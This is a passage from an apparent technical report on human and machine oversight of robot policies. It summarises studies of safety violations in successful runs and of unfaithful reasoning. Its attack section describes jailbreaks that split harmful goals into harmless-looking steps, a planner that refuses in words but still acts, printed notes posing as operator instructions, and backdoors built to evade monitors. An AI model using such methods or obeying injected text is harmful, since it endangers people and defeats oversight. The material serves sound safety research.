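Slowing a robot arm shortens the distance it travels too far before someone stops it, but by proportionally less than the cut in speed, because people take longer to notice a slow mistake. When Helander and colleagues slowed their arm from 45 to 15 centimetres a second, the overrun fell from 10.9 to 6 centimetres.

#### The cost in time

If the kitchen robot made every movement at a fifth of its normal speed, the four-minute run would take twenty minutes. It could instead slow down only near objects and people. If it covered the last 25 centimetres of each of the 61 actions at 0.1 metres a second instead of 0.5, each approach would take 2.5 seconds instead of half a second, and the whole run would take about six minutes.

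That is as long as a run with a two-second approval before every action. With the slow approach, though, the reviewer has to notice a problem within about the first 5 centimetres, or the hand will reach its target before the robot receives the stop command. A pause before the action is easier for the reviewer if the mistake is already visible in the plan, but the slow approach is more useful for mistakes that show up only in the motion, such as a hand drifting towards the wrong glass.

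Reviewing a plan takes time, but some of that time can be recovered when the robot carries the plan out. *Trajectory Guidance* (2024) compares direct remote driving with a method in which the operator plans a path first and the vehicle then follows it. Planning made the whole manoeuvre longer, but the driving took 51.2 seconds on average, about 10% less than with direct control, even though the planned paths were longer. A robot that starts with a checked plan might likewise need fewer corrections, but the study tested driving past a construction site, which is very different from a household task such as unloading a dishwasher.

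#### How to slow a learned policy

Developers can't safely slow a robot by running its policy at a lower control rate. In simulations by Cui and colleagues, doing this made most attempts fail. A better approach is to keep the usual rate and command slower motion, as π0.7's speed setting allows, then test whether the policy still does the task well. When the robot slows down, oil still heats and people still walk as fast as before, so robots near people still need automatic separation limits.

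#### The cost in reviewers

Slowing down and waiting also take up the reviewer's time. *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* reports an expert's warning that remote operation is worthwhile only if operators use their waiting time for other work, such as monitoring a fleet. In the six-minute kitchen run, two-second approvals would occupy the reviewer for a third of the time, so one person could in theory serve three robots.

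But someone who switches between three kitchens has to understand a new scene for almost every approval. If that takes 8 seconds, near the lower end of the time Lu and colleagues found people needed to learn the positions of a few cars, the 61 approvals take more than eight minutes. The run then lasts about twelve minutes and the reviewer is busy for two-thirds of it, which leaves too little time for even a second robot at the same pace.

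## What a reviewer of plans does not see in the motion

A reviewer who approves all 61 actions of the kitchen run in advance has seen none of the motion. The wording of a step does not specify most of the movement. The robot may also do something other than what the step describes, and a collision can begin and end between two of the reviewer's checks.

### One approved step, two paths

Suppose a reviewer approves "open the fridge door". The door is 0.6 metres wide and has its handle at the outer edge, so the handle travels 0.94 metres in a quarter turn. The robot could close its fingers around the handle, keep its elbow close to its body and pull at 0.25 metres a second, which would open the door in almost four seconds. It could also hook a finger behind the edge of the door and pull at 1 metre a second, while its elbow swings through the space where someone is making coffee. The door would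 then open in less than a second with sixteen times as much kinetic energy, and the bottles on its shelves would crash against the rail.

Both paths carry out the approved step and end with an open door. A subgoal image of the open fridge would match either path. To prevent the faster path, the reviewer would have to see the motion beforehand, or someone would have to set a speed limit and a keep-out zone.

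A policy can learn careful and careless versions of the same task. Ai and colleagues trained π0.7 on good demonstrations, poor ones and failed attempts, labeled with quality scores from 1 to 5. The quality setting in the model's prompt, which is separate from the subtask, partly determines which version it produces.

Two paths can also differ in risk even when neither causes harm. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (Lyu, Sun et al., 2026) compares a path that skims the edge of a danger zone with one that detours around it early. Both reach the goal without entering the zone, but a drift of a few centimetres would take the robot's hand into it only on the first path.

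### Successful runs that break safety limits

A person who reviews whole tasks checks whether the bowl ended up in the right place. Most robot benchmarks measure success the same way, so a run with a violent collision can still count as a success. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. Its software records forces and positions in existing simulated tasks and checks each run against up to eight limits, without changing the tasks or retraining the policies.

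Three of these limits cap contact force at 200 newtons, one for the arm against furniture, one for a held object against furniture, and one for contacts in general. The robot breaks the others if it pushes an object that isn't part of the task more than 5 millimetres, tilts a held object more than 15 degrees, lets a held object slip more than 2 centimetres, exceeds a cap on joint torque, or touches its arm against itself. The software skips any limit that conflicts with the task. For example, a robot may tilt a bottle to slide it into a wine rack.

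Fan and colleagues tested 24 policies in 22,500 runs. On tabletop tasks, fifteen policies succeeded more than 90% of the time, yet between 18% and 28% of their runs broke at least one limit. In simulated kitchens, 38% to 56% of successful runs broke at least one limit, depending on the policy. Xiaomi-Robotics-1 had the highest kitchen success rate of the nine policies, at 81.9%, but almost half of its successes were unsafe, and it ranked sixth by the share of safe runs.

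These percentages depend heavily on where the limits are set. Fan and colleagues adapted the 200-newton cap from the ISO specification on contact between robots and people, although no people appear in the simulated scenes. On average, 45.9% of successful kitchen runs broke a limit, a share that would fall to 25.5% with a 500-newton cap and rise to 71.1% with a 100-newton cap. The simulator also calculates brief impacts only roughly. Some tasks may be hard to complete within the limits. When the robots had to move an object from a drawer to the counter, every successful run by every policy broke a limit.

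The results show that completing a task is weak evidence that the run was safe, though they don't mean that half of all successful kitchen runs would hurt someone or damage something. With a force cap of 500 newtons and much looser limits on tilt, torque and displacement, 19% of successful kitchen runs and 2.4% of successful tabletop runs still broke a limit. In a small test on a real arm, the researchers checked videos for two kinds of violation and found them in 4 of 26 successful runs.

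In ForesightSafety-VLA, Lyu and colleagues built 66 simulated scenarios whose tasks include hazards such as hot cookware, fragile objects nearby and narrow gaps between two arms. They sorted the runs by whether the robot completed the task and whether it broke a safety rule. The table shows the results for four policies. Every column except the last gives percentages of all runs.

| Policy | Safe success | Unsafe success | Safe failure | Unsafe failure | Unsafe share of successes |
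|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 42 | 6 | 37 | 15 | 12.5 |
| RDT | 30 | 10 | 34 | 26 | 25.0 |
| Diffusion Policy | 24 | 10 | 34 | 32 | 29.4 |
| ACT | 20 | 12 | 31 | 37 | 37.5 |

Here the more capable policies were also safer. Fan and colleagues found no such pattern in their kitchens. Among five policies tested on the same starting conditions, success ranged from 43.1% to 81.9%, while the share of safe runs stayed between 48.9% and 52.0%. The two results may be compatible. A clumsy policy has accidents because it controls the arm badly, so better control helps at first. But the usual training does not penalise a hard shove that still gets the object to the right place, so a policy can become more successful without becoming gentler.

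Once developers measure whether successful runs are safe, they can train for safety too. Fan and colleagues trained π0.5 on pairs of successful runs, one safe and one unsafe, to prefer the safe one. On one set of tabletop tasks, the share of safe runs rose from 85.0% to 90.8% on average, while the success rate fell from 99.5% to 98.7%.

### When the motion departs from the words

In all these successful runs, the robot at least completed the task. It can also do something else entirely while the plan remains correct.

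Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do What You Say*, trained a version of π0 to alternate between writing and moving. Before each step, it writes down the full plan, what it has done so far and what it will do next. On tasks like those in its training data, the written plans were 100% accurate, so a reviewer could have read them all without finding anything to correct. Most failures came from the movements. In one example, the plan was to pick up the alphabet soup, but the arm picked up the cream cheese.

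To address this, the researchers simulate several movements before the robot makes one. For each written step, the policy generates ten candidate action sequences. A simulator runs each candidate until the point where the policy would write its next step, and supplies the camera images the policy needs along the way. GPT-4o, a vision-language model, then receives an image from the start of the episode, the predicted final image and the written step, and judges whether the outcome matches the step. The robot executes the first candidate that passes.

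With this check, the robot succeeded in 94% to 97% of familiar tasks. On new combinations of familiar skills, it outperformed earlier methods by up to 15%. The advantage was largest when the researchers changed the camera viewpoint and the background. The robot then succeeded 45% of the time, over 17% more than with the next best method. Testing ten candidates took about 0.35 seconds.

The simulator in these experiments was a copy of the environment in which the robot then acted, so its predictions were far more accurate than one could expect in a real kitchen. A real robot would need a learned model or a digital replica of the room. The method also can't help if all ten candidates are bad. Because GPT-4o receives no images from the middle of the movement, it can reject a movement toward the cream cheese but would probably accept a dangerous path to the soup.

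#### Old habits and new instructions

Other experiments tested whether policies follow an instruction that conflicts with what they usually do in a scene. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) left the objects in place and changed the instruction to name a different object that was also visible and within reach. On a real robot, π0.5 went for the newly requested object in 10.8% of trials and for the original one in 80.8%. For GR00T N1.7, the figures were 4.2% and 94.2%.

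The new instruction did reach the network. In simulation, Jiang and colleagues could use simple classifiers to identify the requested object from the policies' internal activity, but this information rarely determined where the arm went. They attribute the problem partly to training data that repeatedly pair the same scene with the same target. A policy with more varied training might do much better, so the percentages measure how strong a habit can be, not how often robots in general ignore instructions.

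When *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) replaced an instruction with meaningless characters, the policy made nearly the same movements as before. When the target object was missing, the gripper closed on the air where the object usually stood. Repeating learned movements like this would be dangerous in a home where the policy has learned to clean the sink with bleach, because a reviewer could approve "bring the water" and the robot could pick up the bleach.

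### Reasoning that helps and reasoning that reflects the decision

Some policies also write down their reasons for an action before they take it. A reviewer who uses this text to predict or correct the motion needs it to reflect how the policy actually chose the action. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) calls such reasoning faithful and distinguishes it from functional reasoning, which improves the robot's performance but may not be faithful.

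The researchers looked for a link between explanations and planned paths in Alpamayo, a family of driving models. They compared a version of the model before and after reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, on 200 driving scenes. A human annotator judged whether the two versions gave substantially different explanations and whether each explanation fit the scene. They then compared each version's planned path with the one an expert had driven.

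The additional training often improved the path even when the explanation stayed the same or got worse. However, sideways accuracy improved most reliably when the explanation also improved, so the two were not completely unrelated. Foutter and colleagues call the link inconclusive, and 200 scenes, divided by the annotator into several groups, could hardly support a stronger conclusion.

#### Why matching text is not proof

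Suppose a driving model writes that a fallen tree blocks the lane, that the next lane is clear and that the car should therefore change lanes, and the car does so. Every statement is true and the motion matches the text, but the model may have used the camera image to choose the manoeuvre directly and to produce the explanation separately.

To find out whether the text determines the motion, someone has to change one part and observe the rest. If the explanation cites a tree, removing the tree from the image should change both the explanation and the manoeuvre. If someone replaces "change lanes" with "stay in lane" and the car changes lanes anyway, the text did not determine the manoeuvre. A reviewer who only reads the text and watches the robot can catch a mismatch between them, but can't run this test.

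Foutter and colleagues trained a second model to check whether the scene, the explanation and the path agree, and rewarded a driving policy for passing these checks. On unfamiliar driving data, 61.4% of this policy's outputs were consistent throughout, compared with 43.4% for a policy rewarded only for accurate paths. They stress that consistency is necessary for faithful reasoning but does not prove it.

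They also inserted hazards, such as a falling cyclist, into 66 images. Their policy both recognised the hazard and responded appropriately in 7.6% of cases, against 4.6% for Alpamayo 1.5. Both rates are very low, and they differ by only about two scenes. In the cyclist scene, the policy trained only for accurate paths wrote that it needed to slow down, but then planned to speed up.

#### Changing the text

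*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) reports that changing the meaning of the reasoning in four driving models changed their paths much less than blanking the cameras did. Blanking the cameras leaves a model unable to see the road, so this mainly shows that vision matters far more than text. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) found no correlation between language and action across 13 models, so a model's fluent account of a traffic scene is a poor guide to how well it will drive.

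The results for a robot arm are more troubling for a reviewer. In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied DeepThinkVLA, which writes a short text before each chunk of ten actions. When the text stated an intention to grasp or release something, the gripper's fingers moved as stated in 9.0% of cases, moved in the opposite direction in 14.9%, and moved by no more than 2 millimetres in the other 76.1%. Many of the cases with little movement may be harmless, because the gripper may already have been closed or the grasp may have come in a later chunk, but the opposite movements are harder to explain as harmless.

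Correcting the robot's written reasoning barely improved its performance. When a model steered DeepThinkVLA's reasoning towards accurate statements, its claims about whether it was holding an object went from 69.3% to 90.2% correct, but its task success stayed between 78% and 79%. In another test with 100 runs per condition, the robot succeeded 86 times with its own text, 89 with correct text, 90 with gibberish and 91 with no text. These differences are small enough to be due to chance.

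Alpamayo 1.5 responded much better to the same kind of correction. Correcting its reasoning reduced its collision rate in difficult scenes from 15.33% to 10.67%. In one case, the model was turning left but had relied on the green light for traffic going straight. When the researchers replaced its reasoning with text about the yellow arrow for the left turn, the planned path slowed towards a stop.

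Even DeepThinkVLA follows its written reasoning in some circumstances. Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, tested it on ten tasks set in the same scene, so the camera image doesn't reveal the goal. They first named the wrong objects in the instruction, which made most attempts fail. Then they kept the wrong instruction but inserted the reasoning that the policy would have written for the correct one. This raised the success rate by 47.8 percentage points, though it remained 38 points below normal.

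A likely explanation is that the text matters much more when the image leaves several tasks open than when the scene already suggests what to do. Real kitchens leave many tasks open, so text should have more influence there, but Jiang and colleagues' robots kept reaching for the familiar object in scenes that also left many tasks open. The influence of text seems to depend on the policy, its training and the scene together, so a developer who wants people to review or edit a robot's text should first edit it in realistic scenes and measure whether the motion changes as intended.

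### Events between two checks

A reviewer who doesn't watch continuously may look at a picture every few seconds. If the pictures come every T seconds and an event lasts d seconds, the probability that at least one picture shows it is

P(seen) = min(1, d / T)

If a reviewer gets a picture every T seconds, an event lasting d seconds appears in one only if it starts within the d seconds before the picture is taken. The chance of that is d/T, and an event that lasts longer than T always appears. A 0.2-second collision has a 40% chance of appearing when pictures come every half second and a 2.5% chance when they come every eight seconds. At one frame a second, the limit in Google's guide for its ER 2 planner, the chance is 20%.

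Fan and colleagues reconstructed how long the violations in their simulations lasted. The table applies the formula to the median length of the longest violation in each run. The four-second column corresponds to about one picture per action in Figure's kitchen demonstration.

| Violation | Typical duration | Picture every 0.5 s | Every 4 s | Every 8 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excessive force, tabletop | 0.05 s | 10% | 1.3% | 0.6% |
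| Excessive force, kitchen | 0.2 s | 40% | 5% | 2.5% |
| Arm touching itself, kitchen | 0.4 s | 80% | 10% | 5% |
| Held object tilted, tabletop | 1.2 s | 100% | 30% | 15% |
| Held object tilted, kitchen | 2.85 s | 100% | 71% | 36% |

These figures are a best case for the reviewer, because even a picture taken at the right moment may not show excessive force. The formula also assumes that the event is equally likely to start at any time. If the reviewer looks only when a subtask ends, the arm has usually come to rest and any collision is over, so the real chance of seeing one could be close to zero, however short the subtasks are.

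Even if a robot has ten separate collisions of 0.2 seconds each, a reviewer who gets a picture every eight seconds has only about a 22% chance of getting one that shows a collision.

Scientists who study behaviour know this problem from a method they call momentary time sampling. *Simulation Theory Applied to Direct Systematic Observation* reports that the method underestimates the number of events when the interval between observations is longer than the average event, but does not overestimate the share of time the behaviour takes up. In a typical kitchen run with excessive force, the force exceeded the cap only 1.6% of the time. A reviewer who saw only occasional pictures, even ones that displayed the force, could correctly conclude that the robot stays within its limits about 98% of the time and still miss nearly every violation.

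Some events leave traces that a reviewer can see later. If the robot pushes a salt shaker aside, the shaker is still out of place when the reviewer next looks, although a shift of 5 millimetres is hard to notice without an earlier picture for comparison. Longer periods of danger are also easier to catch. Lyu and colleagues analysed a run in which a robot lifted a pot but broke a safety rule on the way. The arm crossed a forbidden boundary only briefly, but it was too close to at least one hazard for about 62% of the run, so a picture from a random moment would probably have shown a problem.

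Continuous recording avoids the gaps. *A simulated comparison of behavioural observation sampling methods* describes it as the gold standard for observing behaviour, and notes that modern technology lets researchers record first and analyse later. Video at 30 frames a second has a frame every 33 milliseconds, often enough to include even the 0.05-second events in the table. If the robot also logs contact forces, software like Fan and colleagues' can mark the exact moment the robot broke a limit and which limit it was, so the reviewer doesn't have to search four minutes of video. But this review takes place after the glass has broken.

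### What plans show better than motion

Some mistakes are easier for a reviewer to catch in the plan than in the motion. If the planner proposes "pour the bleach into the glass", a person can reject it at once, but the joint data for that action looks the same as for pouring water.

The same is true of steps in the wrong order, such as turning on the toaster oven before removing the plastic wrapping. A reader of the plan can easily spot the mistake, even if each movement on its own is perfect. But the policies in ForesightSafety-VLA needed the least help with this kind of problem. OpenVLA-OFT and ACT both did best in scenarios about the order of actions and worst in those about heat, where safety depends on how close the arm gets to a hot object.

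Lyu and colleagues also varied the instructions, the layout of the scene and the camera images. Tighter layouts and degraded images made the robots considerably more dangerous, and a reviewer who reads only the instructions would miss both. Ordinary rewording of the instructions had little effect on safety. Ambiguous or malicious instructions reduced it sharply, but a reviewer has a good chance of noticing those.

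Whether a task succeeded is also relevant to safety, though success is only weak evidence that the motion was safe. Across most of Fan and colleagues' runs, 58% of the failures broke a safety limit, compared with 22% of the successes. A reviewer with time for only a few recordings should therefore start with the failures, then sample some of the successes.

Pictures taken at a low rate are especially good for catching wrong objects. *FRAMES* (2026) describes a monitor that judges a humanoid's actions from a series of camera images and information about the robot's state. In 100 trials, the monitor detected 48 of 50 failures and accepted 46 of 50 successes. It was right in every trial in which the robot picked up the wrong object or dropped one, even though it received no object names or positions. It had more trouble where contact was hard to see. In one trial, it judged a correct box placement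 a failure because the robot still seemed to be holding the box.

The monitor is software, but a person should recognise a wrong object at least as easily. Someone who had approved "pick up the soup" would need only one picture of the gripper to see that it held the cream cheese, and could stop the robot before it reached the basket.

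## Where attacks enter the stack and which reviewer could notice

The robot that picked up cream cheese instead of soup did so by accident, but an attacker can cause the same motion on purpose, and can do it at a layer that nobody is checking. Liu and colleagues sort the 58 attacks in their survey by the first part of the system that the attacker controls, not by what the robot ends up doing, because the same outcome, such as a broken glass, can have different causes.

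In a robot with a planner, an action policy and a joint controller, an attacker has five main ways in. The attacker can phrase a harmful instruction so that the planner doesn't refuse it (a jailbreak), or place misleading text in view of the robot's camera. Altered images can disturb the action policy. An attacker can also plant a hidden trigger during the policy's training, so that it behaves normally until a particular condition arises. Finally, someone with access to the robot's internal messages can tamper with commands or sensor readings below the policy.

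The first table shows what each attack changes. "Tested" marks a change that an experiment recorded, and "inferred" marks one that follows from how the layers are connected.

| Entry point | Planner's subtasks | Policy's motion targets | Motor commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful instruction | Serve the attacker's goal, openly or in harmless-looking steps (tested) | Carry out those steps (tested, but not with a VLA) | Normal for that motion (inferred) |
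| Misleading text in the scene | Name the wrong object or place (tested) | Follow the wrong subtask (inferred) | Normal for that motion (inferred) |
| Altered images | Unchanged, unless they mislead the planner too (inferred) | Wrong or disrupted (tested) | Follow the wrong targets (inferred) |
| Hidden trigger in the policy | Unchanged (inferred) | Normal until the trigger, then wrong (tested) | Follow the wrong targets (inferred) |
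| Tampering below the policy | Unchanged at first (inferred) | Correct, unless the policy receives false readings (inferred) | Wrong (inferred) |

None of these experiments measured whether a human reviewer would notice the attack. The entries in the second table are therefore inferences, except for two cells based on tests that used software in place of a human reviewer.

| Entry point | Reviewer of subtasks | Reviewer of motion previews | Reviewer of live video |
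|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful instruction | Before any motion, if the steps look harmful (tested with software) | Before each motion, if the objects give the goal away | Once the harm is taking shape |
| Misleading text in the scene | Before any motion, by comparing the plan with the original command (tested with software) | Before the motion, as a path to the wrong place | When the text comes into view or the hand goes the wrong way |
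| Altered images | Only afterwards, if the planner repeats a failed step | One chunk ahead, if the preview uses an accurate view of the scene | When the motion goes wrong |
| Hidden trigger in the policy | Only afterwards, if the planner repeats a failed step | One chunk ahead | When the motion goes wrong, possibly in the last few centimetres |
| Tampering below the policy | Only afterwards, if the planner repeats a failed step | Not at all if the preview uses the untampered targets | When the arm visibly leaves its expected path |

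### Harmful instructions that the planner accepts

The best-known early experiment is Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues' *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (2024), which tested NVIDIA's Dolphins driving model, a wheeled Jackal robot with a GPT-4o planner, and Unitree's Go2 robot dog, which used GPT-3.5. They tried seven harmful tasks on each system, such as colliding with a person, five times each. The systems complied with direct requests in 9 of 105 attempts. RoboPAIR, their program for automatically rephrasing requests, succeeded in all 105. Dolphins only wrote driving plans, but the Go2 physically carried out the actions. *BadRobot* (2024) reports a similar gap, with an average success rate of 25% for direct requests and 65% to 83% for its three jailbreaks.

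The models in those experiments are old, and newer ones are much better at refusing plainly harmful requests. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that six closed models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, accepted at most 2.5% of harmful goals. RoboBrain2.0-7B, a small model made for robots, accepted 83.5% in tests with a sequence of images. A robot that runs a small planner on its own hardware may therefore be much easier to misuse than one that calls a large model over the internet.

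Refusal rates also depend on the tasks. In the baseline tests of *RoboJailBench* (2026), Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, an earlier version of Google's planner, rejected 99% of harmful goals in one set of tasks and 65% in another.

A jailbroken planner still has to issue steps, which a reviewer can often recognise as harmful. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, gave a GPT-4o planner 300 dangerous household instructions in a simulator. Depending on the jailbreak, 32% to 55% of runs ended in the intended harm. A filter that checked the text of each finished plan before the robot moved cut the average rate of harm from 48% to 20%. A person might do better than this filter, but the remaining 20% suggests that some harmful plans are hard to recognise from their text.

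Whether the reviewer reads the planner's verbal reply or the steps it issues also matters. One of the jailbreaks in that benchmark aims to make the planner refuse in words but issue the steps anyway, and 48% of runs with that jailbreak ended in harm. A user who hears the robot decline a request could reasonably assume that it won't act.

A jailbreak of the planner can also affect the layers below it. The Go2's planner could call a function to turn the robot's obstacle avoidance on or off. Robey and colleagues got the planner to turn it off, after which the robot would walk into whatever was in its way. A reviewer could easily spot that function call, but it would be safer not to give the planner that function.

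### Text where the robot will read it

An attacker who can't give a robot instructions directly may be able to place a written note where its camera will see it. In *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) photographed a table with fruit, vegetables and three coloured baskets. They asked three models to plan a simple sorting task, such as putting a fruit in the blue basket, while a printed note on the table pointed to a different action. They ran 5,670 trials, including some with a harmless note. The attacks succeeded 27.0% of the time against GPT-4o, 29.4% against Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% against Qwen3-VL-32B. Liu and colleagues list this as a real-robot study, but the models received only photographs of a robot's workspace, and no robot arm moved.

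Notes that posed as system, operator or safety instructions succeeded in 57% to 80% of trials with GPT-4o and Gemini, while notes that looked like ordinary signs never worked. Attacks on Gemini succeeded 41% of the time when the command spelled out the whole sorting rule, compared with 21% for the simplest command. The researchers think this is because an explicit rule gives the note something to overwrite.

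This kind of attack is relatively easy for a reviewer to catch by comparing the plan with the command. If the user asked for the blue basket and the plan has the green one, the reviewer can spot the error without knowing its cause. The team tested an automated version of this check by calling the same model again with the image, the original command and the proposed plan. The attack success rate fell to 4.1% for GPT-4o, 2.9% for Gemini and zero for Qwen.

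On Gemini, the attacks that got past this check were mostly notes presented as safety notices. A remote reviewer could fall for those too, since someone who has never been in the kitchen has no obvious reason to doubt a sign that says a basket is out of use.

The planner's written reasoning would help a reviewer notice the attack. In 99.9% of 1,105 successful attacks, the explanation mentioned the paper note. Even if the explanation poorly describes how the model made its choice, it would alert the reviewer to a note worth checking.

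Covering all text in the image before the planner received it stopped every attack in 5,400 trials. But it also prevents the robot from reading useful text, such as the label on a bottle of bleach.

Text can also reach the planner without appearing in the camera's view. *AuthGuard-R* (2026) lists speech transcripts, web pages, the robot's memory and messages from other agents as sources. A reviewer of live video would see none of these. Memory is a particular problem because, as Liu and colleagues point out, the planner can retrieve a malicious entry again in later tasks, long after the original source has gone. Only 2 of their 58 attacks cover memory and similar context, so researchers have barely tested this.

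Some attacks are meant to keep the robot still. *AuthGuard-R* describes false but plausible warnings that leave a robot stopped or distracted. A reviewer with only a stop button can't do much about these attacks, and may mistake each stop for sensible caution. The reviewer would need the authority to dismiss a warning and enough knowledge of the room to do so safely.

### Attacks on the action policy

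The action policy can fail even when the instruction is correct and unaltered. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that a patterned ball three centimetres across lowered the success rates of the policies π0 and RDT by 31.2% to 39.9% on average. The effect was larger in tasks that required precision or two arms. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026), which covers OpenVLA and π0, reports that one attack with altered images left a policy with success rates of 0% to 7% on four sets of simulated tasks.

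In all of these cases the instruction was correct, so a reviewer of subtasks would have approved it. A reviewer of live video would see the robot miss, but might not realise that someone had caused it. Robots often fail without being attacked, and a patterned ball is easy to overlook among the other objects in a kitchen. The reviewer would naturally let the robot try again.

The source of the reviewer's video matters too. If the attacker alters images on their way from the camera to the policy, a reviewer with a separate camera sees the real scene and can tell that the hand is going to the wrong place. A preview drawn on the altered image would look fine, because it would contain the same false information that the policy received.

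#### Hidden triggers

With a hidden trigger, a reviewer has even less to see beforehand. Some triggers are visible objects, but in *State Backdoor* (2026) the trigger is only a slight change in the robot's starting position. The robot then fails to put a block in a cup, or barely moves a tennis ball that it should push, and both failures look like clumsiness.

The policy can also seem normal for most of the movement. In *SilentDrift* (2026), the arm follows its usual path until the final approach, then drifts smoothly away from it. Suppose the drift begins 10 centimetres from a glass. A hand moving at 0.5 metres a second covers that distance in 0.2 seconds. At 0.1 metres a second, it takes one second. A remote reviewer who needs two seconds to respond would be too late at either speed.

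Motion previews would show the drift slightly earlier, but with one-second chunks like π0.7's, they would give the reviewer less than a second of warning. The reviewer would also have to notice a deviation that the attacker has designed to look smooth.

Even software has trouble detecting small deviations. *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (2026) compares several attacks using a test that flags unusual actions. The test flagged 96% to 99% of the triggered actions from two attacks that cause large, abrupt movements, but only 0% to 8% of those from SilentDrift. Without the trigger, the policies in these three attacks still completed 82% to 91% of their tasks, so a buyer who tried out such a robot on everyday chores would probably be satisfied with it.

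### Tampering below the policy

An attacker below the policy can change the messages that carry commands and sensor readings between the robot's programs. In the survey by Liu and colleagues, only 6 of the 58 attacks and 2 of the 61 defenses involve this messaging software, networks or outside services. These counts measure what researchers have studied, not how often real attacks happen. One study in the survey demonstrated that encrypting the messages isn't enough if the attacker can steal the keys.

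Suppose an attacker makes every angle reading sent to the elbow controller from the earlier example 0.05 radians too low. The controller's target is 1.00 radians. If we ignore gravity, it turns the joint until the sensor reads 1.00, when the true angle is 1.05. The hand, 30 centimetres from the elbow, ends up 1.5 centimetres from where it should be.

The effect on force is worse. If a soap dispenser blocks the arm at a true angle of 0.95 radians, the controller receives 0.90 and computes an error of 0.10 instead of 0.05. The torque doubles from 5 to 10 N·m, and the hand presses with about 33 newtons instead of 17. The approved subtask, "press the soap dispenser", and the motion target are both unchanged.

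Neither a preview nor a log that recorded the false readings would reveal this. A person watching through a separate camera might notice a large error, but 1.5 centimetres is easy to miss, and the extra force may be invisible until something breaks.

Some safety limits are more reliable than others when the reported angle is false. A torque cap doesn't depend on the angle, so it would still limit the push unless the attacker had changed the cap. Enforcing a keep-out zone requires the angle, so a safety filter could let the hand cross the boundary while calculating that the hand was still outside.

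False readings can also affect the layers above. The action policy uses joint positions as an input, so it may compute the wrong targets. A planner that receives a false report of success will go on to the next step, and the reviewer may approve a subtask that would make sense if the report were true.

### When every step looks harmless

Attacks on the planner therefore tend to leave readable evidence, while attacks lower in the stack can leave the approved plan unchanged. But if the planner passes on latent vectors instead of text, as in Helix 02, a jailbreak could change the robot's goal without producing any readable subtasks.

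Readable steps can also fail to reveal a harmful goal. In one of Robey and colleagues' tests, the task was to deliver a bomb on the Go2's back, and the resulting code contained commands to walk forward one metre and sit down. Neither command is dangerous by itself. The researchers point out that whether walking forward is harmful depends on what is in front of the robot.

In *Jailbreaking Embodied LLMs via Action-level Manipulation*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that harmful goals split into harmless-looking steps got past the safety checks of eight older models more than 80% of the time.

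A household version could have three subtasks: "pick up the tea towel", "put it on the hob" and "turn the left knob". A reviewer who judged each one in isolation could approve all three and allow a fire. The danger comes from combining the last two, which other steps may separate. A run of 61 actions has 1,830 possible pairs, too many for anyone to check one by one. A reviewer who switches between three kitchens may not have seen the towel being put on the hob.

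The full list of steps would help the reviewer, and so would the original request, because tidying a kitchen doesn't require turning on the hob. But the simplest aid is a current picture of the scene. A reviewer who looks at the hob before approving "turn the left knob" will see the towel and doesn't have to remember it. A picture is much less useful if the earlier step was to fill a glass with bleach, because the reviewer would need the record of earlier steps to know what the glass contained.

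## Machine reviewers at the fast layers and when they call a person

A program can check the hob before every turn of a knob and keep a full record of what went into the glass. It can also keep up with the robot's motion, and safety filters already test distances and speeds up to 150 times a second. But a robot can stay within those limits while reaching for the wrong object. Runtime monitors are meant to catch that kind of error by estimating, as the robot moves, whether the task is going wrong. They can halt the robot or call a person for help.

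### Reading the policy's internal activity

A policy computes many intermediate values, called activations, as it turns a camera image into motion targets. Jiang and colleagues could identify the requested object from these values even when the arm moved toward a different one, so activations can contain information that the motion doesn't show.

SAFE, a detector from 2025, is a small network that turns activations into a failure score. It learns from recorded runs labeled as successes or failures. According to *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, SAFE's developers measured how well the score separates failures from successes, how often the detector raises correct and false alarms, and how soon it raises them.

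Recordings of failures are scarce, and Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, avoid the need for them. They fit a simple linear formula, called a probe, that estimates from the activations how much of the task remains. The training data are successful runs, in which the fraction remaining falls from 1 at the start to 0 at the end. During a new run, the monitor computes

score = estimated fraction remaining − (1 − elapsed time / typical duration)

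If a task typically takes 20 seconds, half of it should remain after 10 seconds. If the probe estimates that 80% remains, the score is the difference, 0.3, and the monitor raises an alarm when the score exceeds its threshold. Once the typical duration has passed, the score of any unfinished run keeps rising, so a plain timer would catch some of the same failures, but the comparison with other monitors doesn't include one.

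Bhardwaj and colleagues tested both methods on 600 simulated runs of π0.5, half of them failures. They compared the monitors at thresholds that gave a false alarm in 5% of successful runs. By the end of the runs, two versions of SAFE had flagged 72% and 77% of the failures, and the probe had flagged 64%. Halfway through, the best of the three had flagged only 37%. Because the policy has already computed the activations, each check takes less than a fifth of a millisecond, so both monitors can check every new chunk without slowing the robot.

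On a real arm, the probe did better than SAFE. The score is how often a monitor's output is higher for a moment after a failure than for a normal moment, so 0.5 is chance. Over 120 runs of six tasks, the probe scored 0.78. On pouring coffee beans it scored 0.26, worse than chance, perhaps because a few spilled beans take up so little of the image that the activations barely change. A probe trained only on other tasks scored 0.84 on bean pouring. Neither bean-pouring score is reliable, because each task had only 20 runs.

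### Comparing attention with a successful run

A policy's attention indicates which parts of the image influence its next motion. *OGAM* (Darwish, Yin and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of that attention falls on the objects named in the instruction, the strongest distraction, the gripper and everything else. It then compares this pattern over time with a recording of a successful run, allowing for differences in speed so that a slow grasp still matches a fast one.

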